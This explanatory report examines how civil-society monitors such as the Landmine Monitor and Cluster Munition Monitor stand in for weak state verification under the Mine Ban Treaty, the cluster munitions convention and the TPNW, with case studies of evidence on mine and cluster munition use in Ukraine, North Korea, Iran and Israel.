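# Civil-society monitoring reports as substitutes for state verification in disarmament

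## What is state verification, and why do these treaties have so little of it?

In civil-society monitoring, non-governmental groups with no legal right of access systematically collect and publish evidence about state conduct. In disarmament, they mainly publish three regular reports: the Landmine Monitor, the Cluster Munition Monitor and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Each follows one treaty and also covers countries that never joined it. The treaties belong to humanitarian disarmament, which bans weapons because of what they do to people, with or without the agreement of the major military powers, most of which have not joined.

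State verification means that governments check compliance with a treaty themselves or create a body to do so, using declarations, inspections and technical collection such as satellite imagery. Many other arms agreements use it, but the three humanitarian treaties have little of it. How far civil-society groups can make up for this now matters beyond these weapons, because some of the most important states might also stay outside a treaty on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time).

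A party is a state bound by the treaty in question, and all other states are non-parties. Non-parties include states that have signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, although under international law they should not undermine it.

### The three treaties

The Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, opened for signature in December 1997. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel landmines, which a person sets off by stepping on or near them. Parties must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, with extensions for the worst-affected countries. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counted 166 parties and 31 states outside the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since left. The last withdrawal, Poland's, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).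 That leaves 161 parties, not counting any state that joined in 2026. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan have never been parties. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), now merged with the Cluster Munition Coalition as the ICBL-CMC, publishes the Landmine Monitor.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions followed in 2008 and was inspired by the earlier treaty, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG. It applies the same prohibitions to weapons that scatter smaller explosives over an area. Many of these explosives fail to go off and lie in the ground like mines. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) put the membership at 124 countries in September 2026, a figure that probably includes signatories yet to ratify. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine are not members. The same merged campaign produces the Cluster Munition Monitor and the Landmine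 Monitor.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) dates from 2017 and entered into force in 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, as allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported. The conference closed on 4 December with a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty, which makes consensus easier to reach. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian organisation that also clears mines, publishes the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (Ban Monitor).

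### What a full system contains

Trevor Findlay, then head of VERTIC, a London research centre on verification, wrote in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), the journal of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), that verification has three functions. It detects violations, deters states from committing them, and lets parties show that they comply. Honest governments also benefit, because without some outside check their neighbours have only their word that they are complying.

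The legal scholar Mika Hayashi (2006) argued in *The Ottawa Convention on Landmines in Two Perspectives* that the core of a verification system is whatever tests the contents of a state's reports on its own conduct. In her view, the reports themselves do not count as verification.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has most of what a full system needs. Its parties declare their weapons and relevant industrial plants, and a permanent body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, sends inspectors to compare the declarations with what is on site. An Executive Council of member states handles doubts about compliance between the annual meetings. A party that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place it names, without first asking the other party to explain itself. The visit goes ahead unless the Council votes to block it within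 twelve hours by a three-quarters majority.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty relies mainly on instruments. About 300 stations around the world record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive traces. They run continuously, whether or not anyone suspects a test, and a state planning one can do little about sensors outside its borders. On-site inspection is the backup. The treaty's 51-member Executive Council would have to decide on a request within 96 hours, with 30 votes needed to approve it. No one can request an inspection yet because the treaty has not entered into force, although the stations are already operating.

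### The Mine Ban Treaty's own tools

The Mine Ban Treaty sets out its verification measures in two articles. It has no sensor network or permanent inspectors and, as Findlay pointed out, its text does not even contain the word "verification."

Article 7 covers self-reporting. Each party must send the UN Secretary-General a transparency report within 180 days of the treaty taking effect for it, and must update that report by 30 April every year. The report covers:

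- the laws and other measures the party has adopted to carry out the treaty
- the types and numbers of mines in its stockpile, and its progress in destroying them
- the location of mined areas, and what it has done to warn the people who live there
- the technical characteristics of mines it has produced, and the closure or conversion of its factories
- the mines it is keeping to train deminers and test detection equipment

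The UN's disarmament office compiles and circulates these reports, but no official body is responsible for checking them. Findlay still thought them worth having, because a detailed declaration gives everyone a baseline for judging later conduct. He was less satisfied with the rule that lets parties keep mines for training. The treaty does not specify how many they may keep, and he compared this gap to the scientific whaling clause that Japan had used to continue hunting whales.

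Article 8 is the procedure for a party that suspects another of cheating. It works as a ladder:

1. The suspicious party sends a Request for Clarification through the Secretary-General. The other party has 28 days to answer.
2. If the answer is late or unsatisfactory, the asking party can take the matter to the next annual meeting, seek the Secretary-General's help in settling it, or propose a special meeting. A special meeting needs the agreement of a third of the parties within 14 days, which at 161 parties means 54 governments. It must then convene within another 14 days.
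3. The meeting can dismiss the matter or authorise a fact-finding mission. Either takes a simple majority of those voting.
4. The mission consists of up to nine experts from a list that the Secretary-General keeps. They must give at least 72 hours' notice, and they can stay for 14 days, with no more than seven at any one site unless the host agrees to more.
5. The experts report back to the parties. A two-thirds majority can then ask the state to put things right, or suggest other steps, including "appropriate procedures in conformity with international law".

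Findlay rated a mission's powers once it is in the country as close to the best practice of the time. He found no right for the host to refuse a mission. The host must also help inspectors speak to everyone who might have relevant information, and he knew of no earlier arms control agreement that required this. The host may shield sensitive equipment or keep the experts out of a particular site, but it must then show its compliance in some other way.

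Getting a mission into the country is much harder. The waiting periods can add up to 59 days between the first letter and the experts' arrival, assuming the special meeting decides on its opening day, which no rule requires. Hayashi concluded that a state could probably hide a production site or a stock of mines in that time. Findlay worried less about the delay, since an inspection request rarely comes as a surprise under any treaty, than about the lack of routine monitoring. A state violating the landmine treaty can remove the evidence without the routine monitoring it would face under a chemical or nuclear treaty.

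He also saw a political problem. Without a technical secretariat or a small council, the parties cannot resolve a minor or accidental breach quietly, so a party with doubts has to raise them before the whole membership. Because there are no routine inspections, requesting a mission amounts to a public accusation. He thought it quite possible that no party would ever request one.

The two scholars read the final step of the process a little differently. Findlay took "appropriate procedures" as the usual diplomatic code for sanctions, or for referral to the Security Council or the International Court of Justice. Hayashi stressed that no rule obliges the parties to act on a damning report, and that the treaty does not specify what follows if a state ignores their advice. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, names the General Assembly and the Security Council as the bodies to turn to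 next. The two readings are compatible, since the parties may escalate a case but are not required to.

Article 8 can confirm a violation only once a government suspects one, because it provides no means of detecting violations that nobody has noticed.

### The other two treaties

The Convention on Cluster Munitions keeps these rules on reporting and requests for clarification but omits most of the procedures that follow them. Article 7 sets the same deadlines of 180 days for the first report and 30 April for the updates. Under Article 8, a party that receives a request for clarification has the same 28 days to reply, after which the asking party can take the matter to the next meeting of the parties. However, a third of the parties cannot force a special meeting, and the text does not provide for a fact-finding mission. The parties may adopt further procedures.

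The TPNW relies on other bodies for inspections. A new party makes a single declaration about any past or present nuclear weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. After that, a party without such weapons must keep whatever safeguards agreement it already has with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or conclude a comprehensive one if it has none. Under safeguards, the agency uses accounts and inspections to check that nuclear material in peaceful use has not gone into weapons. If a nuclear-armed state joined, a "competent international authority" would verify the dismantling of its arsenal, but the treaty leaves the parties to designate that authority.

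TPNW parties face more inspection than mine-ban parties do. But most of these inspections would happen without the TPNW, because nearly all its parties had already accepted safeguards under the older Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA learns very little from safeguards in the countries that have warheads. The United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom admit its inspectors only to civilian sites that they have offered for inspection.

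### The bargaining of 1997

Governments that wanted to act on landmines after 1996 had two routes. Australia, Russia and the United States preferred the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the standing UN-linked forum for arms treaties, partly because they said only it had the experience to handle verification. Yet some of these governments were among the most doubtful that a mine ban could be verified at all. Russia argued that simple, cheap verification of so complicated a ban was "totally inconceivable". According to Findlay, this fed a suspicion that they favoured Geneva because they expected the treaty to fail there. The Conference works by consensus, and its members could not even agree on a mandate to negotiate. That left the second route, a separate process led by Canada, which was open to whoever supported a ban and included campaigners.

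These supporters then disagreed among themselves about verification. Germany wanted the standard provisions of an arms control treaty, while Mexico wanted none, and most of the African states taking part sympathised with Mexico. Many developing countries saw verification as a Western preoccupation, or as something for enemies like the Cold War superpowers. Canada, which had long championed strict verification elsewhere, took a middle position. It argued that conventional inspection would cost too much and that a cooperative system that helped states comply would suit this treaty better than one designed to punish them.

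Austria's first draft, in February 1997, had no verification provisions, partly because the Austrians wanted to keep it simple and feared delay. Experts who met in Vienna that month found this inadequate, and a revised text let any party request a challenge inspection, with a board of eminent experts to rule on the request within 24 hours. In April, Germany hosted a meeting of 120 states on verification at Königswinter. Some delegations thought the revised draft too intrusive, and the meeting ended without agreement. Austria's third draft was a compromise, and much of the change was in wording: "verification of compliance" became "facilitation and clarification of compliance", and "on-site inspection" became "fact-finding mission". A meeting of all the parties replaced the board of experts.

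Canada was responsible for finishing these provisions at the final conference in Oslo that September. Delegates cut the deadline for the first transparency report from a year to 180 days. They also expanded the compliance article from seven paragraphs to twenty. Most of the additions were safeguards for the inspectors or for the inspected state's sovereignty and commercial secrets.

The ICBL's own draft provided for verification, with a team of experts to follow up any unsatisfactory answer. But many of the groups preferred a quick treaty to a strict one that came late, and some suspected that governments would use the issue to stall. The International Committee of the Red Cross also supported as much verification as possible but urged states not to let the question delay the ban.

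### Why so little seemed enough

Verification is limited partly because mines are small and simple to make, and a mine factory has no distinctive layout or emissions for a satellite to detect. Findlay examined each stage of the weapon's life and found that the difficulty of verification varies considerably. Inspectors could fairly easily count a declared stockpile and watch its destruction, but they could never prove that a country had no other mines hidden away. Smuggled mines would be about as hard to catch as smuggled drugs. Use is easier to detect because people eventually find mines in the ground, though often only after someone has been killed or hurt. A total ban also leaves no permitted numbers to argue about, so a single newly laid mine is evidence of a breach. This is a large part of why Findlay thought landmines were much better suited to monitoring by non-governmental groups than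 chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

States insist on strict verification when they fear "breakout", a sudden exit from a treaty that leaves the others exposed. Hidden nuclear warheads, for example, could decide a war. Findlay reported that nobody in the mine talks seemed worried about anything comparable. Most governments regarded mines as defensive, and an illegal minefield would most likely appear during an invasion, which would itself be a far greater concern for the victim. Hayashi, approaching the question from the legal side, similarly found it hard to see why other parties would need to re-equip their armies with mines if one party secretly did so.

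The recent withdrawals weaken this argument less than they might seem to. Findlay had named Finland, with its long Russian border, as a country that did consider mines essential to its defence. Finland is now one of the five countries that have left the treaty. UN News (2025) reported that all five cited the change in their security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. So some governments clearly do think mines matter in a war. But the five left openly, after giving formal notice. They were worried about Russia, which was never a party, so stricter inspection of the parties would not have helped them.

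The argument doesn't work for nuclear weapons, because even a few undeclared warheads would matter enormously. That is why the TPNW could not rely on transparency reports alone and had to involve the IAEA.

The last reason was money. Governments were already paying for two new verification bodies, for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, and the UN was asking them for voluntary support for its weapons inspectors in Iraq. Steffen Kongstad, a Norwegian diplomat writing in the same issue of *Disarmament Forum*, recalled that the mine-affected countries themselves opposed a secretariat because they did not want the treaty to take money from mine clearance. Findlay nonetheless thought that even a modest secretariat would have been worth the money. In 2001 the parties set up a small Implementation Support Unit, which has no power to inspect anyone.

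### States outside the treaties

None of these legal tools applies to a non-party. India does not have to submit a transparency report on its mines, and no party can send Russia a Request for Clarification under Article 8. As Hayashi noted, the ban is a treaty rule that binds only the states that accept it, so other states can still use antipersonnel mines lawfully, within the limits of the general laws of war. The negotiators knew that an absolute ban would keep big powers out. They refused the United States an exception for the Korean peninsula because they thought one exception would lead to others. Hayashi called the absence of the big powers regrettable but a necessary trade-off for an absolute ban.

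States can also leave these treaties. Withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty takes effect after six months or, if the state is in an armed conflict at that point, when the conflict ends. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn and no longer have any obligations under the treaty. Ukraine has instead declared the treaty's operation suspended for the duration of its war with Russia. Landmine Monitor considers this unlawful, which would mean that Ukraine still has all its obligations, including the yearly report.

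Governments can watch non-parties with their own satellites and intelligence services, but they have no duty to publish what they find, and Findlay expected technical methods to be weak at detecting objects as small as mines. The parties' official paperwork on non-parties consists largely of those states' own statements. For example, a table that UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, published for the 2025 meeting of the parties lists each non-party's position on the Mine Ban Treaty. The entry for Armenia is a statement from the signing conference in December 1997.

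The ICBL created the Landmine Monitor in response to the treaty's weak checks, according to *International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons, 2000), a summary of a talk by two of the campaign's leaders. From its first edition in 1999, the Monitor covered every country, whether or not its government had signed the treaty.

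## How does the Landmine Monitor gather and grade its evidence?

The ICBL decided to create the Landmine Monitor in June 1998, six months after governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty and nine months before it took effect. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (the project's full name since 2009), nobody had systematically tracked how governments were responding to mines before then. Campaigners met in Dublin to compare ways of doing the work, and a core group of five organisations took charge of it. More than eighty researchers contributed to the first report, a 1,100-page volume published in May 1999 for the first meeting of the parties. A new edition has come out before each annual meeting since.

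The preface to ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the 27th edition, describes the Monitor as an attempt by civil society to hold governments to their obligations by collecting and analysing public information. It repeats the founders' statement that the Monitor is not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime. Researchers sometimes make field visits, but the Monitor does not send them into danger or report from war zones, so it depends on what other people have seen, filmed or dug up on active front lines. The preface also calls the Monitor the "de facto monitoring regime" for the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which is fair mainly because no official body does this monitoring.

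### The yearly cycle

The editorial team for the 2025 edition had twelve members. Five worked on ban policy, which includes use, production, transfers and stockpiles. Six covered contamination, casualties and help for survivors, and one covered funding. They researched and drafted the edition between January and October. Most of it covers 2024, but the findings on mine use cover mid-2024 to October 2025.

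The team also had a network of more than a dozen researchers covering more than 30 countries, far fewer researchers than in 1999, plus help from local campaigners. Since the Monitor reports on 197 states, the editors must cover most of them from a distance. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *The people* lists the country researchers for 2022, who included campaigners, journalists and academics. One person covered twelve countries and territories in the Middle East and North Africa. Iran and South Korea each had a researcher. The list is not exhaustive, but it has nobody for Russia, Ukraine or North Korea.

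The footnotes to the 2025 edition show that, for states party to the treaty, the editors start with the yearly transparency report. They add speeches at treaty and UN meetings, notifications to the UN, military press releases, UN inquiries, submissions from human rights groups and a great deal of local news. They also use event databases, especially the Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Project (ACLED), which logs violent incidents around the world. For the war in Ukraine, they rely heavily on soldiers' posts on Telegram and X. Some of the field data comes from governments with a stake in the findings. Colombia's official database attributes 708 of the country's 1,007 mine incidents in 2024 to dissidents from the FARC guerrilla movement, and the editors use these figures although the Colombian army is fighting the group. The database is somewhat more credible because it leaves 77 incidents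 unattributed for lack of evidence.

The researchers put many of their questions to governments in person, often around diplomatic meetings. They interviewed Ukraine's delegation in Geneva in June 2024 and Thailand's UN ambassador in New York in October 2025. In July 2019 an official at the defence ministry of Myanmar, which has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, told the Monitor that the army lays mines around its positions when its numbers are small, and around infrastructure such as microwave towers. Such an admission is among the strongest evidence of mine use available, but it cannot show what the army did in 2025.

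A Monitoring and Research Committee reviews the drafts. In 2025 its members were five non-governmental organisations, the leaders of the editorial teams and senior ICBL-CMC staff. This expert review isn't independent of the authors. Mark Hiznay represented Human Rights Watch on the committee and also worked on the ban policy team, and a footnote about Russian mines cites one of his posts on X. Human Rights Watch also carried out the main field investigation behind the first findings on Ukraine. The footnotes partly make up for this, because an outsider can usually trace a claim to its source and judge it.

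The Monitor's preface invites governments and others to send comments and corrections, and the editors update the online country profiles as well as the yearly report. Some sources have named Croatia, Nicaragua, the Philippines, Thailand and Venezuela as past producers of mines, but all five deny it, so the editors leave them out of the count of confirmed producers and explain why in a footnote.

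### Evidence of use, production, transfer and stockpiling

The editors can report that a government has used antipersonnel mines only if they know that the weapon is banned, that it was laid recently, and who laid it.

The editors cannot always tell how a device was set off. Several Soviet-designed mines in Ukraine, including the MON series, can be set off by remote command, which the treaty allows, or by a tripwire, which it does not. A photograph of the mine alone may not show which method was used. In the Sahel region of Africa, the editors often cannot confirm whether a roadside device exploded because someone stepped on it or because an attacker triggered it.

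Researchers usually have to infer when a mine was laid. If a farmer steps on one along a path that the village uses every day, it was probably laid recently, though heavy rain and floods can carry old mines into places that used to be safe.

The type of mine can sometimes identify the user. Russian forces have used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022, according to the ICBL's 2025 edition. Ukraine has never stockpiled the PMN-4, and it has neither the POM-3 nor the system that launches it. A delivery canister found with POM-3 mines carried markings from 2021. That evidence points to Russia even if no one saw the mines being laid. But both armies stockpile the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that rockets and drones can scatter, so finding one doesn't show who put it there.

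In Myanmar, the editors have reviewed photographs of army-made mines that opposition groups captured every month from January 2022 to August 2025, in virtually every part of the country. The photographs are good evidence that the army deploys mines widely, but weaker evidence of who laid the mine in any particular explosion, since whoever captures a mine can lay it again. The local press is little help, because outlets tied to the army report incidents blamed on its opponents, outlets tied to the opposition report incidents blamed on the army, and the two rarely cover the same incident.

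Production leaves more paperwork, at least in an open country. Every year the Monitor's researchers check the online tenders of Munitions India Limited, a state arms manufacturer. Between 2016 and 2023, these included components for three types of antipersonnel mine. The tenders for late 2024 and early 2025 included no orders for the parts a factory would need well before further production. For Russia, the researchers rely more on factory markings, military exercises and interviews with weapons designers in the Russian media.

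Transfers are easy to document when the supplier announces them. The United States announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, on 20 November and 2 December 2024, but did not disclose the types or quantities. Ukrainian soldiers later posted pictures that revealed one type. The Landmine Monitor also reported that Iran had advertised antipersonnel mines for export, which shows that Iran was willing to sell them but does not prove a sale.

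Stockpile figures depend most on what governments choose to declare. Outsiders know that Ukraine missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its antipersonnel mines because Ukraine has reported that it still holds close to 3.4 million of them. Tuvalu has never sent a transparency report, so the editors can only write that it is "not thought to possess" any mines. Laos, which is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, last sent a voluntary report in 2011 and has promised a new one.

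### The producer list

The 2025 edition lists twelve producers. Only four (India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea) appeared to be actively making or developing antipersonnel mines. The other eight (Armenia, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Vietnam) are listed because they have not renounced future production. The Monitor removes a former producer only when it does so, however long its factories have been idle.

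Under this rule, Singapore remains on the list because the state has not committed to ending production, even though its only known manufacturer, a company linked to the government, said in November 2015 that it no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines. In November 2024 Singapore told the UN that states have a sovereign right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban might be counterproductive. The editors have also changed the listing of the United States as its policy changed. They removed it in 2014, put it back in 2020 after the Trump administration lifted the ban on production, and removed it again after the Biden administration prohibited production in June 2022.

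The rule is sensible because outsiders can check a public promise but could easily miss a closed factory starting up again, particularly when mines are so simple to make. However, anyone who reads the list as a count of working factories will get a total three times too high.

The rule also gives an odd result for parties, which renounced production when they joined. By late 2025 the editors had collected considerable evidence of mine production in Ukraine. One group was raising money online to 3D-print parts for 10,000 mines that drones would drop. Another organisation, which claimed to receive requests directly from the military, appeared to have been mass-producing mines since at least January 2025. In its transparency report from April 2025, Ukraine insisted, in capital letters, that it does not produce antipersonnel mines. The editors described the evidence as disturbing and printed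 it beside the denial, but they listed only non-parties as producers, so the list included Singapore but not Ukraine.

### Grades of wording

The Monitor's wording tells readers how confident the editors are. The table shows how they used the main terms in 2025.

| Wording | What usually lies behind it | Example from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| "Has used", "documented" | Physical remains, captured mines or admissions that point to one force | Russia, Myanmar |
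| "Reports indicated" | Accounts from neighbours, local groups and the press, with little direct access | Iran, North Korea |
| "Indications" | Several pieces of evidence pointing the same way, with the scale or place unknown | Ukraine |
| "Alleged" | An accusation that the other side denies | Cambodia |
| "Not possible to verify" | A gap in one piece of evidence, often its location | Posts showing Ukrainian drones dropping mines |

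These grades form a loose scale, which the editors do not always apply consistently. The headline findings of the 2025 edition list Ukraine under "increasing indications", but the chapter on use opens by stating that the Monitor "identified new use" by Ukraine, in the same sentence as Russia and Myanmar. Landmine Monitor's press release returned to "indications".

The wording can also separate whether mines were laid from who laid them. Thailand accused Cambodia of mining their shared border in 2025, and Cambodia denied it. In June 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Statement on compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty intersessional meeting* (2026) still left open whether antipersonnel mines were in circulation there at all. The 2026 edition of the Monitor, released on 24 November, was firmer about the mines but did not name who used them. It reported evidence of use by "unconfirmed actors", according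 to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press story.

### Ukraine from 2022 to 2026

Ukraine is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, so any use of antipersonnel mines by its forces breaks the treaty. The first serious evidence of such use came from Izium, an eastern city that Russian forces held from 1 April to 10 September 2022. Human Rights Watch researchers went there soon after the Russians left and interviewed more than 100 people. In January 2023 the organisation reported that Uragan rockets had scattered PFM mines near Russian military positions in and around the city, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Both armies have these mines, so the type could not show who had fired them. The locations were stronger evidence, because Russian forces had little reason to scatter mines over their own positions. In March 2023 a UN commission of inquiry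 concluded that Ukrainian forces had "likely" used rocket-delivered mines in Izium.

A few months later, a stronger clue turned up in photographs posted by someone clearing explosives in the region. They showed warhead sections whose index numbers matched the rocket model that carries PFM mines, 312 to a rocket. One section had the Ukrainian word for "from" handwritten on its side, followed by a name related to an organisation in Kyiv. Human Rights Watch then found a photograph from August 2022 of the same section, with matching factory markings and handwriting. The person who had posted it apparently ran a Kyiv charity that had donated money to the war effort. Soldiers often write donors' names on munitions, and a Russian rocket is unlikely to have carried this one.

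Ukraine neither accepted nor dismissed the finding. Its foreign ministry said in January 2023 that the authorities would study the report. In June 2024 Ukraine announced that its security service had opened a pre-trial investigation into mine use by "unidentified military personnel". Its delegation told the ICBL that it could not say who was responsible until the investigation ended. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) described the investigation as still open in December 2025, three years after the mines were fired.

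For a while, the Monitor's public wording followed this official process. When the 2024 edition came out, Human Rights Watch summarised its position on Ukraine by saying that officials were "investigating reports" of use at Izium. The 2025 edition was firmer about Izium, where it found "credible information" of use by Ukrainian forces. It also described "increasing indications" of new use in 2024 and 2025. The evidence behind the new phrase came largely from the people fighting the war:

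- In January 2025 a Ukrainian unit posted pictures of soldiers handling American M692 artillery shells, each of which carries 36 antipersonnel mines. Russian channels later showed the same type of mine on the ground in the Kursk and Kharkiv regions.
- In February an account associated with a Ukrainian drone battalion posted a video that appears to show drones dropping antipersonnel mines on Russian trenches.
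- In April a commander on the Zaporizhzhia front talked to the French newspaper *Le Monde* about using homemade antipersonnel mines called "ginger cookies".
- In May a Ukrainian soldier described on video a device called the K2, which a drone drops and which then throws out four tripwires.

The editors could not verify where any of these mines had landed. Some of the material also came from Russian soldiers and Russian channels, which have an obvious motive to blame Ukraine. But Ukrainian soldiers had little to gain by inventing breaches of a treaty that bound their own country. For at least one 3D-printed mine, both armies posted evidence of the same design, which the Ukrainians called the "Wing" and the Russians the "Soap Dish". The evidence is perhaps clearest for the American mines, since the United States announced the transfer, Ukraine displayed the shells, and the Russian side photographed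 the mines on the ground. All this evidence leaves little doubt that Ukraine used antipersonnel mines, but it does not show how many.

In 2026 Landmine Monitor's headline findings stated that Ukraine had been using antipersonnel mines and listed it with Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran as countries with new use, according to ABC News. The story gives no evidence for the change in wording. The most likely explanation is the build-up of soldiers' own posts and the arrival of American mines, since the chapter on use had already "identified" Ukrainian use a year earlier.

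The 2026 edition also reported new use by armed groups in twelve countries, including Colombia and Togo. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new production and acquisition alongside new use in its summary. Sputnik's *人权组织：基辅方面违反国际公约生产并使用杀伤人员地雷* (2026) reported that the edition had found Ukraine actively producing mines. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in the matter, but its claim fits the evidence that the editors had published in 2025.

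Other groups had been blunter for some time. *Clearing the Mines 2025 report reveals worst ever violations*, which announced another annual landmine report, referred in late 2025 to grave breaches arising from Ukraine's use. At the press conference for the Monitor's own 2025 edition, its staff said they had been reporting new use by Ukrainian forces since 2022 (UNOG Newsroom, *UNIDIR Press conference*, 2025). Yet in its statement to that year's meeting of the parties, ICBL said only that a breach would occur "should Ukraine use and/or produce" antipersonnel mines. Anyone who read only that statement would have badly underestimated the evidence. The campaign was trying at the time to bring Ukraine back into full compliance, which may explain the softer language.

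### North Korea and Iran

North Korea and Iran are non-parties that do not let outsiders investigate freely. In 2025, the editors set out their evidence of new use by both countries, and the 2026 edition named both again.

Most of the evidence on North Korea came from South Korea. South Korean authorities and media reported North Korean soldiers laying mines on the three roads through the Demilitarized Zone in April 2024. That June, South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff said that several explosions had injured and killed soldiers doing this work, which continued anyway. They reported more casualties in March 2025 and further construction that June. South Korea is hardly a neutral source, since it is technically still at war with the North, but it watches this strip of land constantly, its reports are specific, and the accounts run over two years. According to South Korea, the North also notified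 the UN Command, which supervises the armistice, of plans to fortify the zone.

The evidence from North Korea's border with China is thinner. It comes mainly from the Korean Campaign to Ban Landmines, which told the Monitor that North Korea was laying mines to stop defectors and smugglers. In August 2024 Chinese authorities warned residents of one border district to keep away from the river because floods could shift mines. The warning suggests there were mines nearby, but it doesn't show whether they were newly laid.

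For Iran, the evidence comes mostly from human rights groups and the pattern of casualties. Haalvsh, a group that follows events in the south-eastern province of Sistan-Balochistan, alleged to the Monitor that the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, place unmarked mines there and move them from time to time. Communities on both sides of the border described mine incidents that followed activity by the Guards. The victims were farming or carrying fuel in areas where they ordinarily worked, so the Monitor inferred that the mines might be new, though it acknowledged that it was difficult to know when they were laid. The 2025 entries on Iran and North Korea quote no reply from either government.

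The published evidence of mine use was weaker for Iran than for Ukraine, where soldiers had filmed their own mines. Yet in 2025 the Monitor's headline findings listed Iran among the states that had used mines, with the phrase "reports indicated" underneath, and reported only "indications" of use by Ukraine. The editors may have been more careful with Ukraine because they would have been accusing it of breaking a treaty it had joined, while Iran has never accepted the ban.

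## How does the Cluster Munition Monitor trace use and transfers by states outside the ban?

The Cluster Munition Monitor shares its researchers and wording rules with the Landmine Monitor, but it often has better evidence. Almost all its findings on use and transfers concern non-parties. The Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) records no report or allegation that any party has used cluster munitions since governments adopted the convention in 2008.

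### Why cluster munitions are easier to trace than mines

A cluster munition is a rocket, missile, artillery shell or bomb that opens in the air to release smaller explosives, called submunitions. The container then falls to the ground, and submunitions that fail to explode lie nearby, often with their markings still legible. These duds supply much of the evidence of use, and they are also a large part of why campaigners wanted the weapon banned.

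An attack is also easier to date than the laying of a mine, because a cluster munition sets off dozens of explosions almost at once. Residents hear and sometimes film them, and the submunitions leave a recognisable scatter of small craters. There are also fewer possible attackers. Volunteers can 3D-print parts for a mine, but most cluster munitions need artillery, a rocket launcher or an aircraft, which the Cluster Munition Coalition cites as one reason few armed groups have ever used them. Because the weapons are factory-made in standard models, the Cluster Munition Monitor could identify at least 15 types used in Ukraine between February 2022 and July 2025.

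### From a photograph to a user

An attack on Metula, an Israeli town on the Lebanese border, shows how an identification works. The suspected user was Hezbollah, which is an armed group and not a state, but researchers would follow much the same steps with an army. The investigators came from Human Rights Watch, whose staff also work on the Monitor's chapter on use and transfers. Human Rights Watch's *Israel* (2026) sets out the evidence for the attack of 4 March 2026:

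1. **The photograph.** An Israeli police spokesperson reported that day that a cluster munition had hit northern Israel, and attached a picture of an unexploded submunition. The researchers could not confirm where the photographer took it. They did look for earlier copies online and found none, which makes a recycled picture less likely.
2. **The weapon.** The object appeared to be a BRB1-type submunition. A 122mm rocket carries this type and reportedly holds between 45 and 56 of them.
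3. **The site.** A resident said the military had counted about 50 craters, which fits one rocket. By the time the researchers visited in May, workers had repaved the road, but seven craters of the right size and pattern remained. A journalist's photographs from before the repaving showed more.
4. **The user.** Hezbollah had claimed a rocket attack on Metula that day. The same type of submunition had also turned up in southern Lebanon in September 2024, apparently thrown out of a Hezbollah store that Israel had bombed.

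Hezbollah told Human Rights Watch that it had not used cluster munitions and did not possess any. That is hard to believe because Hezbollah claimed responsibility for the rockets. The case depends on both that claim of responsibility and the police photograph, which would have proved very little on its own.

Identifications most often fail at the last step, determining which army used the weapon. A submunition's type indicates who designed or made it, but many armies may own the same type. The Cluster Munition Coalition lists at least 36 states reported to have Russian or Soviet cluster munitions, including Ukraine. When Uragan rockets hit the village of Husarivka in March 2022, the rocket model was not enough to establish which army had fired them. Russian forces held the village at the time, which was stronger evidence, and *The New York Times* attributed the attack to Ukraine. An army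 can also fire captured ammunition, so even a type that only one side bought does not prove who fired it. In Ukraine, soldiers have also been taking submunitions out of their containers and dropping them from small drones, which leaves no rocket or shell to examine.

A submunition found on the ground does not always come from a cluster attack. A 2024 photograph from southern Lebanon showed a Chinese-made submunition with its stabilising ribbon still folded. The ribbon should have unfurled if the submunition had fallen from a rocket in flight, so the coalition thought a strike on a storage site had probably thrown it out. In other cases, the attack is established but the user is not. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the 2026 edition established that someone used cluster munitions in northern Mali in May 2026 but could not confirm who.

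### A North Korean dud in Ukraine

In early May 2025, after an attack on their position, Ukrainian soldiers posted photographs of a small unexploded cylinder. It looked like the American M42 artillery submunition but had Korean lettering and the designation "JU-90". A Monitor researcher in South Korea identified it from the photographs. Part of the lettering was obscured, but enough was visible to make out "Juche", the name of North Korea's state ideology. The Cluster Munition Coalition described this as the first public evidence that North Korea had produced and transferred cluster munitions.

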